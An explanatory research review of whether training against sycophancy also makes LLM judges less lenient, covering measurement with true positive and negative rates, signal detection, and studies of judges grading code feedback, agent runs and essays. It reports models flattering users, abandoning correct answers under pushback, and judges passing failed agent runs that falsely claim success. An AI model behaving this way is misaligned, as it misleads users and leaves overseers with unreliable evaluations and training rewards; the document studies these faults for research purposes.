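# Whether anti-sycophancy training also reduces leniency in LLM judges

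## What are sycophancy and judge leniency, and why might one training change both?

Sycophancy in a large language model (LLM) is the tendency to give a user's views, wishes or work more support than the evidence warrants. Developers train their models against it. They also use many of the same models to grade other models' answers and people's essays and code, and these graders often pass work that should fail, a fault called leniency. Both faults result in undeserved approval, so one might expect training that reduces sycophancy to make a model a stricter grader too. That expectation depends on one of several possible explanations of what happens inside the model.

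A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in current systems) that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts those numbers on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Preference training is fine-tuning on comparisons. Someone picks the better of two replies, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make replies of that kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate preference model to predict people's choices, then uses that model's scores as the reward while training the assistant.

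### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a language model given an ordinary prompt to score, rank, or pass or fail a piece of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical wordings for such prompts. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two replies. Another variant adds a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

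Leniency is mostly a problem with pointwise scores and pass/fail verdicts. A judge that must choose between two replies has to reject one, so being equally generous to both doesn't affect its choice. Pairwise verdicts are used to compare models and to supply AI-generated preferences for training, according to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), while *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that need a calibrated absolute score.

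When a judge's verdict serves as a training reward, wrongly passing an output affects what the model learns. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual setup. The judge receives a question, a model's output and one criterion from a rubric, and answers True or False. If it answers True, the output receives that criterion's weight as reward, and the training algorithm then makes high-reward outputs more likely. Nothing in this procedure checks the verdict, so a mistaken True adds as much reward as a correct one and trains the model to produce more outputs like the one wrongly passed.

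### Three forms of sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment it should have corrected or resisted. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Researchers have measured several behaviours that fit this definition, all called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and its tests include an example of each form relevant here.

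*Opinion-following* means adopting an answer or view that the user has stated. When users asked a factual question and added a tentative but wrong guess at the answer, models' accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.

*Yielding to pushback* means dropping a correct answer after the user objects. For example, a user asked GPT-4 which country grew the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India.

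*Over-praise* concerns the user's own work. For example, a model comments more warmly on a poem when the user mentions having written it than when they don't. Sharma and colleagues measured this as feedback positivity, the share of passages that received more favourable feedback than they did with a neutral prompt.

Over-praise looks like the form of sycophancy closest to grading, but the sycophancy score can miss it. The score is the difference between how positive a model's feedback is when the user seems to like the text and when the user seems to dislike it. A model that gave every poem the same high praise, whoever wrote it, would score about zero even though it would be a terrible judge.

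### How leniency differs

Leniency is a judge's tendency to pass or over-score work that a sound standard would fail or score lower. It doesn't require a user, and many judging set-ups have none. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 general-purpose models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student Python programs, and the same models then labelled each item of feedback valid or invalid. The judges saw the problem, the student's code and the feedback, which came from another model or an earlier run of the same one. No one had given an opinion of the feedback or would be disappointed by the verdict. Most of the judges still accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback.

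Jain and colleagues call this an "agreeableness bias". They define it only by the lopsided error rates and leave the cause open, though the name suggests a social motive. Not all judges err in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, concludes that model-based checkers tend towards accepting answers, but it cites one reward model that rarely passed wrong answers and rejected a large share of correct ones.

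Sycophancy and leniency can overlap when the user is also the author of the work being judged, as when a student pastes in an essay and asks for a mark. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used a simple version of this situation, in which a model sees a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and must output whether the answer is correct. The reward for calling a wrong answer "correct" was a number *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, while the reward for correctly calling it wrong was fixed at 1. Whenever *s* exceeded 1, the model earned more reward for passing a wrong answer than for failing it. The resulting behaviour could equally be called sycophancy or leniency. Most judging isn't ambiguous in this way, because the judge isn't assessing a user's own claim.

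### The shared-parameter hypothesis

The argument that one training should change both faults has four steps. Preference training rewards agreeable answers. This strengthens a tendency to approve that extends beyond any one kind of conversation. The tendency depends on parameters that the model uses both to talk with users and to grade. Training that weakens the tendency in conversation should therefore weaken it in grading too.

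Early research found that preference training rewards agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to describe 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset, then fitted a statistical model of which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6%. Claude 2's preference model also ranked a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the common misconceptions tested.

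Newer work has weakened this step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three preference datasets and found that the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one only slightly more often than the reverse, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models, using the copies their developers had released after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example prompts and replies, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, and larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote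 many of the example replies, so preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly. Even so, the simple explanation that sycophancy originates in preference training looks doubtful. The hypothesis can still hold, because it requires a general tendency to approve that underlies both sycophancy and leniency, and it matters little which stage of training produced that tendency.

The argument depends more on the step from agreeable answers to a *general* tendency to approve. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) supports this step. It trained models to hold their position against appeals to authority, then tested them on kinds of pressure absent from the training, including planted wrong answers and flattery tied to ownership of a text. Sycophancy fell in these tests too, across five base models, and the paper attributes this to a general mechanism of social agreement. But all of the tests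 kept a user in the conversation, so they show only that the change can spread from one kind of social cue to another. Going from a chat to a grading task with no social cues is a larger change in setting.

Other results suggest that agreeing with a user and approving of a text are different things. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested became more critical of a text when the user disliked it, so their sycophancy made them harsher. Different forms of sycophancy also moved in opposite directions during training. In all three model families that Yang, Zehr and colleagues examined, the model fine-tuned on example replies yielded to pushback less often than the base model, which had only learned to predict text, but agreed with the user's opinions more often. For OLMo 3, yielding fell from 78.4% to 60.5%, while agreement rose from 71.6% to 79.6%. In SmolLM3, yielding fell from 65.9%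 in the base model to 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training, then rose to 53.4% after fine-tuning on example replies. A single underlying tendency would not predict this pattern, although the base models' scores are rough because many of their replies are malformed.

A developer who prompts a general-purpose model to grade uses the same weights that answer users, as Jain and colleagues did with all 14 of their models. Grading and conversation therefore share parameters in a trivial sense, but the hypothesis requires that the particular weights that produce undue agreement in conversation also help produce undue passes in grading. This may not be so, because a model can easily use different parts of itself, or the same parts differently, for two tasks. Analyses of models' internals have already separated some forms of sycophancy from one another.

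The last step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Training against sycophancy might teach a narrow rule, such as keeping the original answer when a user objects, without changing the common tendency. That rule would not apply to a grading prompt in which nobody objects. The hypothesis therefore requires transfer, a change in a behaviour that the training did not target. To test this directly, researchers could measure how much bad work and how much good work a model passes as a judge, train sycophancy out of it using only conversations, and measure both again. No published study appears to have done this.

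### Three rival accounts

Sycophancy and leniency may have separate mechanisms. On this view, sycophancy is a response to a cue from the user, and leniency is what the model does by default when there is no cue. Anti-sycophancy training would then help when the grading prompt contains a cue, such as a note that the author is proud of the work, but would otherwise leave the judge's leniency unchanged.

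Sycophancy and judge leniency could be correlated across models even if their mechanisms are separate, because training on a lenient judge's scores can make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rubrics rewarded replies for validating the user's views. A small Llama model trained for 1,000 steps on a judge's scores under these rubrics showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than one trained under rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it; a random set of 20 gave gaps in both directions. But this effect comes through the training data, so it can occur even if judging and chatting don't share parameters.

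Both behaviours may instead come from a *tendency to accept whatever the context asserts*. A user's mistaken belief and a student's "therefore *x* = 4" are both assertions in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that when users asked for an analysis of a famous poem and credited it to the wrong poet, assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that models accept the framing of a user's question at high rates even before they are trained as assistants, so this acceptance is unlikely to come from learning to please users. Sycophancy can also be reduced without addressing social motives. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) brought it close to zero by having models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite.

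Like the shared-parameter hypothesis, this account allows one training to change both behaviours, but their predictions differ when the prompt describes good work as bad. A general tendency to approve should still make the judge generous, whereas a tendency to accept assertions should make it harsh.

Leniency may also be a failure to find errors. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models it this way, with a judge that evaluates the work properly with some probability and otherwise guesses, usually "correct". If the judge evaluates properly 60% of the time and guesses "correct" in 90% of the remaining cases, it will pass 96% of good work and 36% of bad work, even with no inclination to please anyone. On this model, training that only made the judge guess "correct" less often would make it fail more good work as well as more bad work, and it would be no better at telling them apart.

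Some apparent sycophancy also comes from difficulty checking answers. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues pressed eight models to accept wrong answers to logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026). The models gave in 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted the answer, and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues combined. On the harder puzzles, they gave in on 3.5% of the items they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those they could not. Two of the models were also run at their maximum reasoning setting, and neither gave in on any puzzle. If judges accept bad work for the same reason, better checking would make them stricter, and training them to resist pressure would have little effect.

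Missed errors probably don't explain everything, though. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs that averaged 96.5% accuracy. Accuracy was about the same with the barest prompt and the most detailed one, but the rate of leniency dropped from 81.3% to 52.4%. Because the judges made so few mistakes, this shift concerns a small number of borderline verdicts. On those verdicts, at least, a judge's readiness to say "pass" can change substantially with little effect on its overall accuracy.

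## How is leniency measured, and how lenient are LLM judges?

Measuring leniency takes two numbers, because a judge can reject good work or accept bad work. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good work that a judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of bad work that it rejects. For most of their judges, Jain and colleagues reported limits of 0.96 for TPR and 0.25 for TNR. If a judge with exactly those rates saw 100 works, 60 of them good, it would pass about 58 of the good works and 30 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 88 passes instead of 60.

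If training raised this judge's TNR to 0.50, the judge would look less lenient, but that figure alone would not show whether it had become better at spotting faults or just more likely to fail anything it graded.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two changes. It assumes that each work gives the judge some amount of evidence of quality. The evidence varies from work to work, following one bell curve for good works and another, lower on the scale but equally wide, for bad works. The judge passes every work whose evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Discrimination*, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *threshold*, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

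d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad work that the judge passes, or 1 − TNR. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.96) is 1.75. For the judge above, d' is 1.75 − 0.67, or about 1.08, and c is about −1.21. A judge with c = 0 would wrongly fail good work as often as it wrongly passed bad work, and a negative c means the judge leans towards passing work.

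The table compares this judge with two judges that training might produce. Both of the trained judges reject half of the bad work. The "shifted" judge differs from the original only in its cutoff, while the "sharper" judge still accepts 96% of the good work.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | d' | c | Passes per 100 works | Correct verdicts per 100 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.08 | −1.21 | 88 | 68 |
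| Shifted | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.08 | −0.54 | 72 | 72 |
| Sharper | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.75 | −0.88 | 78 | 78 |

Only the sharper judge has become better at telling good work from bad. The shifted judge now fails about six more good works. Pass counts and accuracy can hide this difference. The shifted judge's pass count is the closer of the two to the true 60, and its accuracy has risen because four in ten of these works are bad. If only one in ten were bad, the same shift would lower its accuracy from 89% to 82%. Even c changes for both judges, because the midpoint between the two curves moves when they move apart. A study therefore needs to report TPR and TNR together.

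### A judge that guesses

The guessing model in *Judging the Judges* describes the same two rates differently. If P_c is the probability that the judge evaluates a work properly, and P_+ the probability that it says "correct" when it guesses, then:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Adding the two equations gives P_c = TPR + TNR − 1, and then P_+ = FPR / (1 − P_c). For the judge in the example, P_c is about 0.21 and P_+ is about 0.95. On this reading, the judge properly evaluates about a fifth of the works and passes nearly all the rest.

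The two models can lead to different conclusions about whether a judge has improved. The shifted judge's d' has not changed, but its P_c has risen from 0.21 to 0.36, which is an improvement under the guessing model. In that model, a judge that only becomes less inclined to guess "correct" keeps the same sum of TPR and TNR, so raising its TNR to 0.50 would lower its TPR to 0.71. A trained judge with a TNR of 0.50 and a TPR of 0.80 would be worse by d', which would have fallen to 0.84, but better by P_c, which would have risen to 0.30.

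The simple formula for d' can also mislead because it assumes that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small open models answering factual questions, using the probability that a model gave its own answer as the evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Equally wide curves would give a line with a slope of 1 when z(TPR) is plotted against z(FPR) as the cutoff moves, but the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If a judge had a slope of 0.6, moving only its cutoff until TNR reached 0.50 would leave TPR at 0.91, and the simple formula would show d' rising from 1.08 to 1.35 although discrimination had not changed. Cacioli's models were answering questions, not judging other work, so the right slope for a judge is unknown.

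A study can avoid choosing between these models by asking the judge for a score, such as 1 to 10, instead of a bare verdict. Each possible pass mark then gives a TPR and an FPR, and plotting these pairs traces a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen good work outscores a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. Changing only the threshold doesn't affect this area, whatever the shape of the bell curves. But an intervention may change more than the threshold. Cacioli predicted that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would move only the threshold, but found that raising it changed the area too.

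### Judges with an answer key

Leniency varies a great deal with the task, and judges do best when the prompt contains the right answer. In *Judging the Judges*, eleven language models and two string-matching programs marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with the accepted answers supplied. There was little room for dispute, since individual human markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, which correspond to a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 91%. Llama 2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, so it failed almost no correct answers and passed about a third of the wrong ones. JudgeLM 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, leaned toward failing answers, with a P_+ of only 0.19.

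GPT-4 Turbo was lenient mainly toward vague answers. It rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. A judge's true negative rate (TNR) therefore depends on which faults the test contains, so two studies can report different rates for equally lenient judges.

More recent judges with an answer key make few mistakes, but some err mostly by passing wrong answers and others by failing correct ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes. On 124 answers where nearly all of its judge designs agreed, this share was 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other OpenAI models, and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. An earlier Gemini model had written the answers, so some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may be a bias towards answers from related models.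 *SLMJury* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for small models and finds that 60–65% of its three best judges' errors were wrongful passes.

The share of a judge's errors that come from passing bad work is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work is good. In the worked example, this share is about 93% when 60 of 100 pieces of work are good. It falls to about 50% when 95 of 100 are good, although the judge is just as lenient.

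### Judges that must find the fault

Jain and colleagues' judges of programming feedback had no such key, but they did see each program's test results and a corrected version from the model that wrote the feedback. Human experts labelled 5,973 feedback items from six of the 14 models and found 453 of them, about 7.5%, invalid. With so few invalid items, a judge's accuracy is almost useless as a measure of its leniency. A judge that passed everything would be right 92% of the time, while one that accepted 96% of valid feedback (its TPR) and rejected 25% of invalid feedback (its TNR) would be right 91% of the time.

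Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR of the 14 judges, at 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, at 83.8%. Those rates give a d' of 1.07, almost the same as for a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. By the simple formula, then, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an example of the shifted judge, which is stricter but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

More than a quarter of the invalid feedback items got past all 14 judges, and only 2% were caught by all of them. This is consistent with leniency being partly a failure to find errors, but it doesn't prove it, because judges that all needed overwhelming evidence before rejecting anything would also let the same subtle faults through.

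Voting helped a little. A simple majority of the judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate, or TNR) and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate, or TPR).

Their other remedy leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the total. If a share *g* of a model's feedback is valid, a judge will pass a share P of it, where:

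P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can solve this for *g*. In the worked example, P is 0.876, and (0.876 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) gives the true value of 0.60. Dividing by 0.21 magnifies errors, so an error of two percentage points in P becomes an error of nearly ten in *g*. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting 14 values of *g* and the 28 judge rates together to the 196 pass rates from every model judging itself and every other model. They also penalised solutions that departed from the human labels.

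Without human labels, the fit was off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. When it was anchored with human labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto. The method assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it judges. A developer who retrains the judge has to estimate both rates again, because the training might have changed them. The method also corrects only the average, so it doesn't help a developer who uses individual verdicts as training rewards.

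### Judging the work of agents

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 27 models as judges of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating a computer. The judges had to decide whether agents had completed their tasks in 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge saw the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

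Wrongful passes outnumbered wrongful fails by about three to one across all the judges, and by two to one among the strongest. Failed runs made up 57% of the set, too small an imbalance to explain those ratios. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of successful runs and rejected 88.9% of failed ones, so strong current models can be almost as accurate on failed runs as on successful ones. At the other extreme, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successful runs but rejected only 46.3% of failed ones.

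Differences in discrimination are clearer in a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed on. The rates below come from Sun and colleagues, and d' and c are calculated from them using the formulas above.

| Judge, on the hard runs | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 1.21 | −0.72 |
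| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 64.6% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 98.8% | 1.5% | 0.09 | −2.21 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected far more failed runs than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but it was a much worse judge because it also rejected over half of the successful ones. Sonnet's main fault was its threshold for passing a run. The subset has only about 86 successful runs, so the small gap in d' between Sonnet and Opus means little.

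On the full set, d' is about 2.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8, which is hard to believe given the results on the hard runs. Qwen3-VL-30B scores this high because z climbs steeply near 100%, and it marked only about one of 440 successful runs as failed. Two more such mistakes would have lowered its d' to about 2.4. A single pair of rates is a poor basis for comparing discrimination when one of them is close to 100%, as tends to be the case for lenient judges.

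Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the agent's own account of what it did. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass. This supports the idea that models accept whatever the context asserts, even when there is no user to please, but the support is limited because the deleted text also listed the agent's actions, which are real evidence. Deleting only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A cleaner test would keep the actions and reverse the closing claim.

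### Overrating on a scale

LLM judges can also be lenient when they give scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with those of trained assessors. The models rated between 45% and 67% of the passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. Their average ratings were about half a point to nearly a full point above the assessors'. The models were about equally confident in their right and wrong ratings, so their confidence did not help identify the errors.

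Part of this asymmetry comes from the scale itself. A passage that deserves 0 can only be overrated, so even random errors raise the ratings of irrelevant passages. Yu and colleagues also asked the models which of two passages was more relevant. In 24% to 45% of pairs, a model contradicted itself when the passages swapped places. When its answers were consistent, it picked the better passage 85–93% of the time. These results look more like difficulty telling the passages apart than a fixed tendency to overrate them.

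Average scores can also make an inaccurate judge look accurate. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), five recent models scored 302 answers that human experts had also scored, and four of the five were lenient. Grok 4.3's average was only slightly too high, but its individual scores were well above and below the experts', and these errors cancelled out.

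### Where judges are stricter than people

Other studies have found judges that are too harsh. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that ChatGPT marked essays lower than human raters did, while Llama models stayed closer to the human marks. Newer models show the same pattern of harshness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive current models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with human raters on seven sets of graded work. All three gave lower scores than the humans on six of the seven sets, as did more expensive models from the same companies.

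The gap was widest for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two of five levels, and none of the three models put more than 4.2% there. Rounding explains some of this gap. Nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, which raised the human marks by about a quarter of a level on average. They suggest that the rest may come from conventions that the raters followed but that were not in the models' instructions. They proposed this after seeing the results and have not tested it. The low marks are not inevitable, since one specialised model, which returns only probabilities for each permitted mark, agreed with the human marks on the essays about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

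Harshness also appears in pass/fail judging. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of two human raters. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, which gives a TPR of 85%, a TNR of 97% and a positive c of about 0.4. It tended to fail true but incomplete answers, which people were willing to accept.

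Judges seem most lenient when they must find a fault themselves, or when the work comes with a confident claim that it succeeded. They are often strict when they apply a written standard that people apply loosely. If judges had a general tendency to approve, we would expect them to mark essays generously too. These results therefore count against the simplest form of the shared-parameter hypothesis, but they don't refute it, because a harsh reading of the rubric could outweigh that tendency.

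### What a transfer test needs

The before-and-after test of transfer proposed earlier needs the same grading prompt both times, and the prompt must not mention an author whom the model might try to please. Researchers must also confirm that the training reduced sycophancy, because otherwise unchanged leniency would not be evidence against transfer. The test should use tasks on which the model is lenient before training. Adding a task on which it is already strict, such as essay marking, would show whether the training simply lowers every mark.

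Measuring leniency requires bad work with known faults. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) offers a good design. It planted out-of-date clauses in some answers, paired each faulty answer with a matched correct one, and counted a catch only if the judge objected for the right reason. It measures discrimination as the share of planted faults caught minus the share of matched correct answers flagged, which equals TPR + TNR − 1, the same quantity as P_c.

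Answers labeled as good also need checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges looked for factual errors in answers, and an answer counted as clean if it had avoided a planted false claim. Human reviewers examined 25 clean answers that the judges had flagged. None was a definite false alarm, and 22 contained some other real error. Without that check, the judges' TPR would have looked too low, and a judge that had become better at finding errors would have seemed only harsher.

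A control model is necessary because any fine-tuning can change how readily a model gives a "pass" verdict. The control should start from the same model and be trained for as long, on examples of similar length and format that are unrelated to sycophancy. The effect of the anti-sycophancy training on leniency is the difference in leniency between the trained model and the control. It is also useful to repeat each judgment, because verdicts can vary. In Sun and colleagues' study, asking the same judge about the same run again changed 6–9% of verdicts at a temperature of 0.7.

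Finally, the test needs enough items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in TNR from 25% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must judge:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.10² ≈ 325 bad works

This assumes that the two models judge different works. If both judge the same works, fewer are needed. About 140 would be enough if 14% of the verdicts changed from "pass" to "fail" and 4% from "fail" to "pass". Several works based on one student's program provide less information than the same number of independent works, because the judge's errors on them are likely to be related.

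Checking whether a judge has become better at telling good works from bad, or has only become stricter, takes more good works than bad ones. If the judge in the worked example reached a TNR of 35% only by moving its threshold, its TPR would fall from 96% to about 93%. Detecting a drop that small with the same power would take about 800 good works per model, again assuming each model judges different works.

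## Are models that give way to users also lenient or pliable as judges?

Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers the most direct comparison of how models behave in conversation and as judges, without retraining them. It presented eight models with the same conflicting arguments, both as a user's objection and as a pair of answers to evaluate. If models already give way less when they evaluate, anti-sycophancy training has less to correct in a judge.

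### The same argument in a chat and in a comparison

The questions came from five multiple-choice sets covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model first answered with its reasoning written out. Kim and Khashabi then picked about 330 to 590 questions per model on which another model had given a different answer. The model being tested was right in roughly half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

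In the chat version, the user's next message contained the full reasoning for the rival answer, and the model had to choose a final answer. In the judging version, a new prompt contained the question and both pieces of reasoning, and the model had to decide which was correct. The table shows how often each model adopted the rival answer, and how often it did so when its own answer had been right.

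| Model | Adopted rival answer, chat | Adopted rival answer, judging | Gave up a correct answer, chat | Gave up a correct answer, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
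| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models switched less often as judges, and the three Llama models gave up about half as many correct answers. GPT-4o mini switched more often as a judge, and DeepSeek-V3's difference was not statistically significant.

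On average, the judging version removed about 14 of the 45 percentage points of wrongful switching. Training against deference couldn't remove all of the remaining 31 points, because a judge also picks a wrong argument when it fails to find the flaw.

Models were also less willing to accept a correct rival answer in the judging version, where they adopted 55.7% of these, compared with 66.4% in the chat version. If correct switches count as true positives and wrongful ones as false positives, the earlier formulas give a d' of 0.54 for the chat version and 0.64 for the judging version, while c rises from −0.15 to 0.18. The judging version mainly made models less ready to switch, and only slightly better at telling good arguments from bad.

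Some of the gap may be due to differences between the prompts rather than to the user. The judging prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, whereas the chat prompt allowed only a letter as the answer. Thinking first could have made the models harder to sway in either setting, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the setting itself.

Other results from the same study show more clearly that phrasing matters. Two kinds of message gave the rival answer without any argument. Models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time when the message was formally worded, and 84.5% of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C". That difference is far larger than the one between chatting and judging, although a model might take the blunter message as an instruction. An ordinary grading prompt contains neither kind of message, so a judge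 would rarely see the wording that models yield to most.

The judge chose between two answers, so the experiment measures pliability, not leniency. It also isolates the effect of the user's presence less well than a test described later, in which only a private grader sees the model's answer.

### Verdicts that bend and verdicts that start out generous

A judge may reject bad work and then reverse its verdict when someone complains. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, measured this pliability in nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was unsafe or whether a machine had written a passage. Each judge first gave a verdict with no pressure. The researchers then asked again with changes that carried no information, such as random characters in the instructions, or challenged the verdict for up to ten turns.

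The scripted challenges were mild doubt, a counterargument, a claim of expertise, and a false report that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the most demanding version, another model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far.

The uninformative changes altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while the model-written challenges altered 62–91%, depending on the task. So repeating a question is a poor test of whether a judge will keep its verdict when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts of the nine judges under uninformative changes (2%), but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

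These rates are high partly because the researchers selected borderline items. On an unselected sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but model-written challenges were as effective as they were on the borderline items.

Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under model-written challenges. *Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophancy usually outweighed accurate reassessment. A simpler explanation, that the judges changed their verdicts at random, also fits the lower figures. A judge that was initially right on 60% of yes-or-no items and then changed its verdicts at random would move away from the correct label in 60% of its changes.

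Pressure did not consistently make judges more permissive either. Changes to yes-or-no verdicts tended to be stricter, such as calling a reply unsafe, while changes on a five-point scale tended to be more permissive. This does not clearly count against a general tendency to approve, because the challenges disputed whatever the judge had first decided, so the direction of the changes also depends on how many verdicts were strict or permissive to begin with.

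Leniency concerns a judge's first verdict, before anyone has objected. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, shows how generous that verdict can be. Its LLM judge gave each reply a severity score and a pass-or-fail verdict. The judge's scores were harsher on average than those of outside evaluators, yet it passed 95.64% of the replies. Almost 19% of all replies passed with a severity score of 3 or more, because the judge generally failed only replies that scored about 3.5 or higher. Some of those passes may have been reasonable, but they resulted from the judge's threshold, not from pressure.

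Training models to hold their answers, which the next section covers, could plausibly make a judge less likely to change its verdict when someone objects. But most judges never receive a reply to their verdict, as *Jagged Judges* points out, so they have no objections to resist. When they do, holding firm would help only if the first verdict was correct. If a judge wrongly passes a student's program and then dismisses a correct bug report, its mistake is harder to fix than if it had given way.

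### Telling a judge to be agreeable

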